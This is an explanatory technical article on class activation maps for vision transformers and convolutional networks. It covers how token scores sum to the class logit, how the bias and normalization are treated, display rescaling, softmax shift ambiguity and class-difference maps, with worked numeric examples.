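# Class activation maps and linear-readout saliency for vision transformers

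## From image patches to a class score

A class activation map is a heatmap over an image that shows how much each region adds to a classifier's score for one class, such as "dog". People who build or audit image classifiers draw these maps because a classifier can get the right answer from the wrong part of the image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023) gives the example of a car classifier. If most cars in the training photographs are on a highway, the road predicts the label nearly as well as the car does, and nothing in ordinary training keeps the network from relying on the road. Its accuracy on similar photographs stays high, so accuracy alone won't expose the shortcut, but a heatmap that is bright over the road might.

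*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar et al., 2026) dates class activation maps to 2016, when they were introduced for convolutional networks, then the usual design for image recognition. They are now also used with vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small square patches. Both kinds of network can end by averaging a grid of vectors and passing the result to a linear classifier. A class activation map applies that classifier to each vector in the grid instead.

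### The grid at the end of a convolutional network

A convolutional network slides small filters, often 3 by 3, across the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, where each number measures how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at that position. Later layers apply their own filters to the feature maps of earlier layers. Every few layers, the network halves the width and height of the grid and increases the number of filters.

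*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, which reduces an image 224 pixels wide to grids of 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7 cells a side. The last grid has 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells, which can also be read as 49 vectors of 2,048 numbers each. Each vector corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels but depends on a wider area, because the filters of successive layers overlap.

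Older networks flattened such a grid into one long vector and passed it to fully connected layers, which overfit easily because they have a separate weight for every position. For ResNet-50's final grid and 1,000 classes, one such layer would need about 100 million weights. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed averaging each feature map instead, which reduces the count for the same grid to about 2 million. The averaging has no weights to fit, and it makes the result less sensitive to an object's position in the image. However, the classifier then receives one vector with no information about what each cell contributed.

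### Patches, tokens and attention

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which does not use convolution. The network cuts an image of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels a side. A 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned matrix turns into a token, the vector that the transformer keeps for that patch and updates at every layer. Tokens have 768 numbers in ViT-Base, the smallest of the three original models, and 1,280 in ViT-Huge, the largest.

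The patch size limits how fine a token map can be. With 14-pixel patches, the same image gives 256 tokens. A larger image also gives more tokens, since the patch size stays the same. At 512 pixels, a model with 16-pixel patches has 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens. A heatmap with one value per token has exactly that many cells, and any smoother picture comes from interpolating between them.

Attention, the operation that lets tokens exchange information, ignores the order of its inputs, so the network adds to each token a learned vector that depends only on its patch's position. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues left out these position vectors, accuracy on ImageNet (a standard benchmark of labelled photographs) fell from 64.2% to 61.4% in a test that fits the classifier to five examples per class. The network can evidently still classify many images correctly without information about patch positions.

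The tokens then pass through a stack of identical layers, 12 of them in ViT-Base. A layer has two parts, attention and a small network that works on one token at a time. The attention formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who designed it for machine translation. Three learned matrices turn every token into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the layer

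1. takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token j, which measures how well the two match;
2. divides each product by √d, where d is the length of a key, because long vectors give large products and large products leave almost no gradient to train on;
3. turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1;
4. adds up the value vectors of all tokens with those weights.

With the queries, keys and values as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, all of this fits on one line:

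Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Step 3 applies softmax, which exponentiates each number and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The resulting weights add up to 1, so a larger weight on one token leaves less for the others (Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*). A layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. ViT-Base has 12 heads per layer, with keys of length 64. A final matrix combines the heads' outputs into vectors of the original length.

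The second part of the layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them. It applies the same weights to every token separately, so token mixing, the exchange of information between patches, happens only in attention. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head spreads its attention weights. They found that some heads already cover most of the image in the lowest layers, and that most heads do in the upper half of the network.

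Both parts use residual connections, a device from the ResNet work of He and colleagues. A block with a residual connection computes a change F(x) and adds it to its input, so that its output is y = F(x) + x. For the tokens z of a vision transformer, one layer is then

z′ = z + attention(z), followed by z″ = z′ + MLP(z′),

with a normalization layer that rescales the tokens ahead of each part. Unrolled over the whole stack, the final token for patch i is the vector that entered at the bottom plus everything the layers added on the way up. This gives some reason to expect that the last token at position i, written h_i, still describes patch i. It gives no guarantee, because much of what the layers add comes from other patches.

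### From many tokens to one vector

The classifier needs one vector per image, and vision transformers obtain it in three ways.

Convolutional networks use **mean pooling**, also called global average pooling. The pooled vector is (1/N) Σ h_i, so each patch counts equally.

**A class token** is an extra learned vector that doesn't correspond to any patch. It joins the sequence before the first layer, so a model with 196 patches processes 197 tokens, and it collects information from the patches through attention in every layer. The classifier uses only the class token's final state, not the final patch tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues adopted this design from language models.

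**Attention pooling** is a weighted average with weights that depend on the image. A learned query q, the same for all images, goes through the matching step above, and the pooled vector is

z = Σ α_i V h_i, with α_i = exp(q · K h_i) / Σ_j exp(q · K h_j),

where K and V are now learned matrices that turn a token into its key and its value. *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (2024) uses a version with several heads and notes that the readout is then no longer strictly linear in the tokens. The tokens enter twice, once in the sum and once in the weights.

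The choice matters little for ordinary classification. Mean pooling did very badly in the first attempt by Dosovitskiy and colleagues because of the learning rate, but it matched the class token with a suitable one. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, compared all three and found similar accuracy. They dropped the class token to save memory. Their hardware padded the number of tokens to a multiple of 128, so adding one token to 256 raised the padded count to 384.

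How the tokens are pooled can matter a great deal for small objects in crowded scenes. In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) drew one small coloured shape among 10 to 50 distractors and trained classifiers on a frozen vision network to name its colour and shape. They tested on pairs of images that differed in the target, and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right. Classifiers given the mean patch token or the network's own summary vector reached at most 3.5%, against 2.8% for guessing, while attention pooling with a single learned query reached 93.5%. The patch tokens contained the answer, but averaging diluted it. If an edit to the image changes M of the N tokens, the mean changes by only about M/N as much as those tokens do, or about 1% for 2 tokens out of 196.

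The same model can be used with classifiers that take different vectors as input, so drawing a map requires knowing the classifier as well as the network beneath it. In *Representation Transfer of Foundation Models for Ultra-Widefield Retinal Imaging* (2026), the classifier uses the class token for the supervised ViT and the first version of DINO, a network trained without labels. It uses the mean of the patch tokens for MAE, which was trained to reconstruct hidden patches, and for DINOv3. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) instead joins DINOv3's class token and mean patch token into one vector of double length. For SigLIP 2, which was trained on images with text and has no class token, the output of attention pooling takes the class token's place.

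### Logit and softmax

The last step is a linear classifier. For each class, it has a weight vector w with the same dimension as the pooled vector z, and a bias b. The class logit is w·z + b, which has no fixed scale and can be negative. The model applies softmax across the classes to convert logits to probabilities, so the probability of class c is exp(s_c) / Σ_k exp(s_k), where s_c is its logit.

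Maps usually explain the logit rather than the probability, which also depends on the logits of the other classes. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.67. Raising the second logit from 1 to 3 lowers that probability to 0.26, although the evidence for the first class is unchanged. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the raw score for a similar reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they searched for images that maximise the output for a class. A search on the probability can succeed merely by lowering the scores of the other classes.

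### What a saliency map is meant to answer

A saliency map assigns a number to each pixel or patch of one image, for one class. Simonyan and colleagues described its purpose as ranking the pixels by their influence on the class score. If the score were a linear function of the pixels, the size of each pixel's weight would give the ranking. Deep networks are highly nonlinear, so they took the derivative of the score at the given image, which measures how the score responds to very small changes in each pixel. Other methods, including class activation maps, divide up the score itself.

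"Influence" covers three different questions, and a map can do well on one of them and badly on the next.

A method satisfies conservation, also called completeness, if the contributions it assigns to parts of the image add up to the score. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) defines two versions. Without a reference image, the contributions must sum to the model's output. With one, they must sum to the difference between the outputs for the image and the reference. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) adopts the second version and suggests a black image as the reference for image networks. For a model with mean pooling directly followed by a linear classifier, Karjauv's *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) shows that the class logit equals the average of the classifier's scores for the individual tokens. Conservation is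 easy to satisfy because it constrains only the sum, so even a rule that assigns the whole score to the top left patch of every image meets it.

The map paints the value for h_i over patch i, but after a dozen layers of attention h_i may carry information from anywhere in the image. Karjauv tested this on ImageNet photographs with boxes around the labelled object, using Swin and MaxViT, which both use attention. At least one cell outside the box had the object's class as its top prediction in 89.2% of images for Swin and 90.3% for MaxViT. With the object covered up, the figures fell to 35.8% and 37.9%, so much of the evidence drawn on the background had come from the object. For ResNet-50, the figure fell only from 34.5% to 28.7%. Neither Swin nor MaxViT is a plain vision transformer, so the exact numbers may not carry over to one, but attention moves information between patches there too.

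Only an experiment on the input can show whether changing a highlighted region would change the class score. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered portions of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. Many current tests do this systematically. Deletion removes pixels from the image, starting with those brightest in the map, and tracks how fast the model's confidence falls. Insertion restores them in the same order and tracks how fast confidence rises. These tests aim to measure faithfulness, meaning how well a map reflects what the model used. Eshghi and colleagues warn that a visually sharp map can be unfaithful, and that a faithful one can reveal an unintended shortcut in the model.

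Karjauv's covering experiment also tested the reverse, hiding everything except the object. The share of object cells whose top prediction was the right class barely changed, from 75.2% to 76.0% in Swin and from 77.3% to 77.1% in MaxViT. So a background cell can have a strong score for the class, and count in full towards an exactly correct sum, while the pixels beneath it do little to help the model recognize the object. However, these figures count only the top predictions of single cells, and hiding the background could still shift the class logit without changing any of them.

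## Class activation mapping: splitting the class score among tokens

A class activation map can add up exactly to the class score when the network ends in mean pooling and one linear layer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this structure to locate objects. The method works because the classifier's weights for a class can be applied to the vector of a single cell as well as to the average.

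### Finding objects without boxes

The first large test was ILSVRC 2014, part of a yearly competition on ImageNet photographs. In its localization task, a program names up to five classes for an image and draws a box for each. The image counts as an error unless at least one guess has the right class and a box that overlaps the object well enough.

Zhou and colleagues took three standard convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet) and replaced the final layers with one new convolutional layer, mean pooling and a linear classifier. They retrained the networks on 1.3 million images using only class labels, without bounding boxes. To get a box from a map, they kept the cells above 20% of the map's highest value and drew a rectangle around the largest connected region.

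The best network using class activation maps had a top-5 localization error of 37.1%, against 34.2% for an AlexNet trained on boxes. This comparison favors the maps. The 37.1% depends on a hand-made rule that draws both a tight and a loose box for the two most likely classes; with the plain procedure the error was 42.9%. The best map also came from a GoogLeNet, so a GoogLeNet trained on boxes is a fairer comparison, and its error was 26.7%. The maps did beat the other method trained without boxes, the pixel gradients of Simonyan and colleagues, which had an error of 46.4%.

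The redesign also reduced accuracy. VGGnet's top-1 classification error rose from 31.2% to 33.4%, and AlexNet's from 42.6% to 51.1%. Adding two convolutional layers to the redesigned AlexNet lowered its error to 44.9%. A vision transformer with mean pooling doesn't need this redesign, because it already ends in roughly the required structure, average pooling followed by a linear classifier.

Averaging also seems to improve the maps. When Zhou and colleagues replaced it with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each feature map, classification performance hardly changed, but top-5 localization error on the validation images rose from 43.0% to 45.3%. They argue that training with averaging rewards the network for finding the whole object, because each additional part that responds raises the average, while only the strongest cell can raise the maximum.

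### Why the token values add up

Let h_1 to h_N be the final tokens, w the classifier's weights for one class, and b its bias. The class logit s is

s = w · (1/N) Σ h_i + b

= (1/N) Σ w·h_i + b

= (1/N) Σ (w·h_i + b).

The second line follows because a dot product with an average equals the average of the dot products, and the third because the average of N copies of b is b. The map consists of the values w·h_i. Each token contributes w·h_i / N to the logit, and its local logit, the score the classifier would give to that token alone, is w·h_i + b. Karjauv writes the last line for both convolutional cells and transformer tokens, since it does not depend on how the network produced the vectors.

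Some implementations plot w·h_i and others plot w·h_i / N. The images are identical because rescaling the map for display removes the constant factor, as *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) points out.

Suppose an image has four patches, whose final tokens have two numbers each. The class is "cat", with w = (1, −1) and b = 0.25, so the cat score rises with the first number in a token and falls with the second.

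| Token | Vector | Map value w·h_i | Contribution w·h_i / 4 | Local logit w·h_i + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | 4 | 1 | 4.25 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | −2 | −0.5 | −1.75 |
| 4 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 2.25 |

The mean of the four vectors is (2, 1), which gives a logit of 2 − 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The contributions add up to 1, and the bias supplies the remaining 0.25. The local logits average to 1.25 without adding the bias separately. Token 2 has a contribution of zero even though its vector is nonzero, because its evidence for the class cancels its evidence against it.

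The sum is exact only if the network pools by averaging, classifies with a single linear layer, and does nothing else to the vectors in between. We can use the same four tokens to see what goes wrong otherwise.

With max pooling, the pooled vector is (4, 2), the largest value in each position. The logit becomes 2.25, while the local logits still average to 1.25. Mean pooling works because it gives each token a fixed share that is the same for every image. Attention pooling and class tokens do not.

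Suppose the classifier has a hidden unit that subtracts the first number from the second and outputs zero if the result is negative. The unit gives 0 on the pooled vector (2, 1). It gives 0, 0, 2 and 0 on the four separate tokens, which average 0.5. The unit responds to token 3 but not to the pooled vector, so averaging the token scores does not give the image's score.

Rescaling causes a similar problem. If the network divides the pooled vector by its length, √5, the logit drops to about 0.70, and the divisor depends on all four tokens together. Many vision transformers have a normalization layer at about this point.

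### Where the bias goes

The bias is the part of the score that does not come from any token. People have left it out of the map, split it equally among the tokens, or included all of it in every local logit.

The oldest practice is to leave the bias out of the map. Zhou and colleagues went further and set the bias to zero in the network itself, reporting little or no effect on classification. In a network that has a bias, a map without it accounts for 1 of the cat logit's 1.25, and the other 0.25 must be stated separately. Sharing the bias equally adds b/N = 0.0625 to each token's contribution, giving 1.0625, 0.0625, −0.4375 and 0.5625, which total 1.25. Applying the readout with its full bias to each token gives the local logits in the table, which Karjauv uses. Dividing these by N gives the equal-share contributions, so the only choice is whether the map includes the bias.

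Shapley values give a reason to leave out the constant 0.25. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, treats the positions in the final grid as players in a cooperative game whose payout is the class score. A player's Shapley value is the amount the payout rises when that player joins, averaged over all orders of joining. These values always sum to the payout with all players minus the payout with none. The cat logit is 0.25 when every token is zero, so the tokens' Shapley values sum to 1. Cai's derivation for general networks needs a first-order approximation. Here the score is linear, so each token adds the same amount whenever it joins (token 1 always adds 1), and the token contributions are exactly the Shapley values.

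The effect of removing a token depends on how it is removed. Setting token 3 to zero and still dividing by four raises the logit by 0.5, because the token contributed −0.5. Dropping token 3 and dividing by three raises the logit by 1.

The argument for keeping the bias is that the model uses it. *CAPE* (Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues, 2024) adds it back at each location to compare classes there, since each class has its own bias. The bias also affects how a single map is read, because it shifts every local logit by the same amount and can change their signs. If the cat bias were 3, the local logits would be 7, 3, 1 and 5, and every token would seem to favour the class. With a bias of −3 they would be 1, −3, −5 and −1, and only token 1 would seem to favour it. The ranking of the tokens and the gaps between them are the same either way, so the ranking is safer to interpret than the sign.

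### From numbers to a heatmap

Before displaying a map, software usually removes its negative values, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and enlarges it to the size of the image. These steps make the map readable, but its values no longer add up to the class score.

Removing the negative values from the cat map leaves 4, 0, 0 and 2. The contributions now total 1.5, which is more than the logit they should explain. The practice comes from object localization, where it helps. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the gradient-based version of these maps, found that keeping the negative values raised localization error by 15.3%, and attributed those values to confusion between several classes in one image. *Weakly Supervised Object Detection with 2D and 3D Regression Neural Networks* (2019) sensibly recommends setting negative values to zero for detection, where only the highest values matter, but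 keeping them for understanding a prediction. Token 3 lowers the cat logit by 0.5, and a map without it can't explain why the score isn't higher.

When the clipping happens also matters. Grad-CAM Elementwise, a variant Cai describes, clips each product of weight and feature before summing them. Token 2 has the products 2 and −2, which sum to 0, but clipping them first gives a total of 2, so the token looks as strong as token 4.

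Rescaling usually means subtracting the map's minimum and dividing by its range. Applied to the full cat map, this gives 1, 0.33, 0 and 0.67, so token 2 now appears at a third of full brightness. The subtraction cancels any bias in the map, so the three ways of treating the bias produce the same picture. A single extreme token can also make the others hard to tell apart. If token 3 had the value −20, the others would become 1, 0.83 and 0.92. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) found such extreme values in quite a lot of images. It favours dividing by the maximum alone, which ignores negative values and allows one threshold for every image. The 20% rule of Zhou and colleagues works on this scale. For the cat map, 20% of the maximum is 0.8, and tokens 1 and 4 exceed it.

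Neither kind of rescaling preserves the size of the evidence. If a class has the map −1, −2, −3, −2, every token lowers its score, but the rescaling that subtracts the minimum turns the map into 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, with a spot as bright as in any other map. Chowdhury and colleagues raise this problem with maps for Siberian husky and Alaskan malamute. The two maps look much alike, and subtracting one from the other reveals little because each has been rescaled separately.

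Enlarging the map adds detail that the model never computed. Bilinear interpolation, the usual method, gives each pixel an average of the four nearest cells, weighted by distance. If the four tokens form a square, with values 4 and 0 in the top row and −2 and 2 below, the pixel in the middle gets (4 + 0 − 2 + 2)/4 = 1, a value that no token has. If the program sets negative values to zero before interpolating, the same pixel gets 1.5.

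*CAMERAS* (2021) identifies interpolation as the only possible outside influence on its maps, and notes that interpolation is more accurate when there is less enlarging to do. It therefore feeds the network enlarged images, which makes the internal grid finer. A finer grid also helped localization in the original experiments, where Zhou and colleagues rebuilt GoogLeNet with a finer final grid. The unmodified GoogLeNet classified better, but its top-5 localization error was 49.3%, compared with 43.0% for the rebuilt version. They attributed the higher error to its coarse grid.

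The same losses affect methods with stronger guarantees. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, describes FullGrad, which in theory divides a network's output completely between its inputs and its biases. The practical implementation discards the last layer's bias term and enlarges the maps of intermediate layers, so the exact sum no longer holds. Anyone checking a class activation map against the logit therefore needs the N raw values and the bias as well as the picture.

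### The same probabilities, a different map

So far, the map has been exact and only its display has been imprecise. But the raw values also have a weakness, which appears when there is more than one class.

Let the class "dog" have weights (0, 1) and no bias. Its map is 0, 2, 2, 0 and its logit is 1. With logits of 1.25 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.56. Now add (0, 2) to the weights of both classes.

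| | Cat map | Dog map | Logits (cat, dog) | Probability of cat | Cat minus dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 4, 0, −2, 2 | 0, 2, 2, 0 | 1.25, 1 | 0.56 | 4, −2, −4, 2 |
| (0, 2) added to both | 4, 4, 2, 2 | 0, 6, 6, 0 | 3.25, 3 | 0.56 | 4, −2, −4, 2 |

The change adds 0, 4, 4 and 0 to the four tokens in both maps, and 2 to both logits. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the two classifiers give the same probabilities for this image and every other. But in the cat map, token 2 is neutral for one classifier and ties for the brightest token for the other.

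Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, describe this as an additive logit shift and show that it can also reverse signs. Subtracting (2, 2) from both weight vectors turns the cat map into −4, −8, −6, −2. The software then clips the negatives and leaves a blank map, though the model still gives cat a probability of 0.56. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tests a more general form of the argument numerically, on 10 classes and 1,000 random hidden states. Across 100 rewritings of the weights, each combining such a shift with a change of coordinates, no probability moved by more than about 3 parts in 10¹⁴, which is rounding error.

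*Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) proves that adding the same grid of numbers to every class's map does not change the prediction, whatever the grid. With a fixed set of tokens, adding a vector v to every class's weights can only add the pattern v·h_i to the maps. If an image's tokens are linearly independent, as 196 vectors of 768 numbers can be, v can be chosen to produce any pattern on that image. The same v then applies to all other images, so it cannot be chosen to set every heatmap at once.

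Gradient-based attribution has the same problem. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same arbitrary function of the image to every logit, which leaves the loss unchanged but changes each logit's gradient with respect to the pixels. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

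That conclusion is a little strong for trained networks. Nobody adds (0, 2) to the weights after training, and the gradients of ordinary networks do look structured, which Srinivas and Fleuret set out to explain. The question is whether training determines the common part of the weights. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes that softmax training does not encourage any systematic relation between image features and a shift common to all logits.

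With cross-entropy, the usual loss, each image's gradient for the weights of class c is (p_c − y_c) z, where p_c is the predicted probability, y_c is 1 for the right class and 0 otherwise, and z is the pooled vector. These gradients sum to zero over all classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the weight vectors from its random initial value. Training often adds weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step and so pulls this sum towards zero. The argument holds only loosely for optimizers such as Adam, which scale each weight's step separately. Still, it suggests that the arbitrary part will often be modest in a classifier trained for a long time with weight decay. Averaging the weight vectors of all classes shows how large it is.

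The ambiguity comes from softmax, so a classifier that gives each class an independent yes-or-no probability does not have it. To remove it, Oh and Noh freeze the trained model, copy its classifier, train the copy as separate yes-or-no classifiers, and draw the map from the copy. The map therefore describes the copy, while the softmax classifier still makes the prediction. Results were mixed on average drop, the fall in the model's confidence when its input is only the image multiplied by the map. For plain class activation maps, it improved from 44.2% to 13.9% on bird photographs with a ResNet-50 but worsened from 31.5% to 43.6% on car photographs with VGG-16. Top-1 localization accuracy on ImageNet rose from 47.7% to 49.4% with ResNet-50 and did not change with VGG-16.

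Splitting the probability instead of the logit doesn't work directly either. Applying softmax to each token's local logits gives cat probabilities of 0.99, 0.15, 0.02 and 0.90, which average 0.52, while the model's actual cat probability is 0.56. Chowdhury and colleagues get an exact split by redefining the prediction as a weighted average of the token probabilities and training the new output layer to imitate the old one. The resulting maps concentrate on features that distinguish a husky from a malamute and suppress those the breeds share, which made them score worse on the common tests of confidence.

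### Maps that compare two classes

The last column of the table, the difference between the two maps, did not change with the weights because both maps gained the same amount at every token, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The values of the difference map average to 0, and adding the 0.25 difference in bias gives the gap between the cat and dog logits, 0.25. With two classes, the probability depends only on this gap, and here it is 1/(1 + e^−0.25) = 0.56.

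The difference map also shows that the tokens are split evenly between cat and dog, and that the bias alone decides the answer. The cat map by itself, with a total contribution of 1, looks like decent evidence for a cat.

Setpal and Liu prove that, for any number of classes, the differences between one class's map and each of the others determine that class's probability, and that adding the same values to every class's map leaves these differences unchanged. Their proof assumes a classifier without biases; with biases, the probability also depends on the differences between them. They needed these difference maps for a training loss that penalizes map values on the background, so that a network learns to rely on the object. With ordinary maps, a network could lower this penalty by shifting all the classes' maps together, without changing any prediction.

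On ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds, this training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 74.8% to 75.8%, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about one point. Setpal and Liu suspect that the free shift explains why two earlier methods, which steer training with ordinary maps, failed to beat standard training on the replaced backgrounds. Their results only partly support this. With a final grid of 7 by 7 cells, the earlier methods reached 73.8% and 74.8%. With a 14 by 14 grid, they reached 75.2% and 75.8%, compared with 74.7% for standard training, even though the shift was just as free.

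A difference map depends on its reference class, the class being subtracted. Suppose "lynx" has weights (1, −2) and no bias. Its map is 4, −2, −4, 2, and cat minus lynx is 0, 2, 2, 0. Tokens 2 and 3 therefore favour cat over lynx, whereas tokens 1 and 4 favour cat over dog. Token 3 counts against cat in the plain map but still helps cat beat lynx, because it counts against lynx even more. Both comparisons are valid, so a difference map is hard to interpret without the name of its reference class.

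*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also uses such comparisons, but to distinguish classes that look almost alike, such as the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala, two blue birds that differ mainly in wing colour. Similar classes tend to have similar classifier weights, so their maps are nearly identical and cover the whole bird. Finer-CAM explains y_c − γ·y_d, where y_c is the logit of the target class, y_d is that of a similar class, and γ sets the strength of the comparison. At the last layer, it uses the weights w_c − γ·w_d in place of w_c. By default, γ is 0.6 and the method averages the maps from comparisons with the three most similar classes. It needs the classifier weights of the similar classes but no images of them.

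Finer-CAM subtracts before it removes negative values. If the negatives were removed first, the cat and lynx maps would both be 4, 0, 0, 2, and subtracting one from the other would leave zero at every token, even though tokens 2 and 3 separate the classes.

A γ below 1 reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it, because only γ = 1 cancels a common shift exactly. With γ = 0.6, comparing cat with dog gives 4, −1.2, −3.2, 2 under the original weights and 4, 0.4, −1.6, 2 after the shift, so token 2 changes sign. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.6 based on performance on two measures, one of which, the relative drop, peaked at γ = 0.8 and fell slightly at higher values.

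The relative drop is how much more confidence the target class loses than its closest rival when the brightest pixels in the saliency map are masked. With the top 5% of pixels masked, Finer-CAM scored 0.192 against Grad-CAM's 0.174 on a set of 525 bird species, and 0.060 against 0.055 on car models. These gains are consistent but small, and the relative drop measures just what Finer-CAM optimizes. The two methods scored almost the same on the usual deletion test, which tracks only the target class. Finer-CAM's score also depended on the reference class. Comparing with the second most likely class gave 0.198, the third gave 0.178, and the fourth gave 0.174, which is no better than using no comparison.

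Eshghi and colleagues count comparison between classes among the field's main directions. Comparison is clearly the better tool for finding what separates two bird species, but it can mislead when used to find shortcuts. When two species share a beach background, the beach mostly drops out of their difference map, which Zhang and colleagues count as noise removal. But if a classifier relies on the highway to recognize both cars and trucks, the car-minus-truck map will be dark over the road, although a car-minus-boat map would show it.

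## When a normalization layer stands between the tokens and the classifier

Dividing the pooled vector by its length lowered the cat logit from 1.25 to about 0.70, and the token contributions no longer added up to it. In a network with a normalization step, the order of normalization and pooling determines whether the contributions add up exactly. If the network normalizes after pooling, a simple correction makes them add up again, but it relies on an assumption that can hide part of a token's influence.

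### What the layer computes

Layer normalization works on one vector at a time. For a vector x with D numbers, it subtracts their mean m, divides by their spread σ, multiplies each position by a learned scale γ_d, and adds a learned shift β_d:

LN(x)_d = γ_d (x_d − m) / σ + β_d, with σ = √((1/D) Σ_d (x_d − m)² + ε)

The constant ε, often 0.00001 or 0.000001, prevents division by zero. Training fixes γ and β, which are then the same for every image, while m and σ are computed from the vector itself.

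CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, uses a simpler normalization that subtracts nothing and has no learned scale or shift. It divides the image and caption vectors by their lengths and scores the match by the dot product of the results, which is the cosine similarity. The caption's vector plays the role of the class weights w.

Division by length suits the four example tokens better than layer normalization does. Each token has only two numbers, and layer normalization would turn any pair of clearly unequal numbers into (1, −1) or (−1, 1) before applying γ and β.

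### Normalizing before or after pooling

If a network normalizes each token, averages the results and applies one linear layer, the class score is still an exact sum of token contributions. The formula is the same as for an ordinary class activation map, except that h_i is now the normalized token. The normalization divides each token by a spread computed from that token alone, so the tokens don't share a divisor.

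If the network averages the tokens before normalizing, it computes one spread from the pooled vector, so every token affects it. Without the bias, the cat score of the pooled vector (2, 1) is 1/2.236 = 0.447. Normalizing the four tokens separately instead gives (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and their scores of 1, 0, −1 and 1 average 0.25.

The two orders give different classifiers, so a map computed for one does not explain the other. They are easy to confuse because software often bundles the normalization and the linear layer into one "head". Applying the whole head to every token of a pool-first network gives 0.25 where the model computed 0.447. It also discards the tokens' lengths. Tokens 1 and 4 both score 1, although token 1 is twice as long as token 4 and moves the pooled vector twice as far.

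### Freezing the scale

The correction is to compute the divisor once, on the pooled vector, and hold it fixed. This makes the score linear in the tokens again, and token i contributes w·h_i / (4 × 2.236). The four contributions are 0.447, 0, −0.224 and 0.224, which add up to the score, 0.447.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, trace the use of this rule in transformers to 2022 work by Ali and colleagues, where it also applies to the normalization layers deeper in the network.

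Layer normalization needs a little more algebra. Let z be the pooled vector, with mean m and spread σ. The class logit is

w·LN(z) + b = (1/σ) Σ_d w_d γ_d (z_d − m) + w·β + b

The subtraction of the mean causes no trouble, because z is the average of the tokens and m is therefore the average of the tokens' own means m_i. Only the division by σ has to be frozen. The contribution of token i is then

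c_i = (1/(Nσ)) Σ_d w_d γ_d (h_i,d − m_i)

where h_i,d is the d-th number in token i. The N contributions add up to the logit minus w·β + b. This remainder is the same for every image, so it can go wherever the ordinary bias goes. Arras and colleagues note that biases in general absorb part of the score when a method splits it backwards through a network. They suggest setting all biases to zero as a test of the code, since the sum should then match the logit exactly.

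Rescaling the map for display cancels σ, which is one number for the whole image, just as it cancels the factor 1/N. Omitting γ or the mean m_i of each token can change the displayed map, and plotting only w·h_i for a pool-first network omits both.

### Why gradient times activation sums to zero

Many programs compute token contributions with automatic differentiation, multiplying the gradient of the score with respect to each token by the token itself. With mean pooling and a linear layer, this gives exactly w·h_i / N. If a normalization layer divides the features before the linear layer, the gradient also includes each token's effect on the divisor.

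For the score w·z/‖z‖, where ‖z‖ is the length of z, the gradient at the pooled vector is

w/‖z‖ − (w·z) z/‖z‖³ = (0.268, −0.537)

Multiplying by each token and dividing by four gives 0.268, −0.134, −0.268 and 0.134. The sum is zero, although the score is 0.447.

The token contributions sum to zero for any tokens and any class. Let f(z) be the class score, where z is the mean of the N tokens h_i. Multiplying z by a positive number t multiplies both w·z and ‖z‖ by t, so f(tz) = f(z). The derivative of f(tz) with respect to t is therefore zero, and by the chain rule it equals z·∇f(z) at t = 1. Token i contributes (1/N) h_i·∇f(z), so the contributions sum to z·∇f(z) = 0.

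Layer normalization has the same property, apart from the effect of the small constant ε. The shift β and the bias b don't affect the gradient. The sum is about ε/σ² times the part of the logit that depends on the image. With σ near 1 and ε = 0.000001, that factor is about one millionth.

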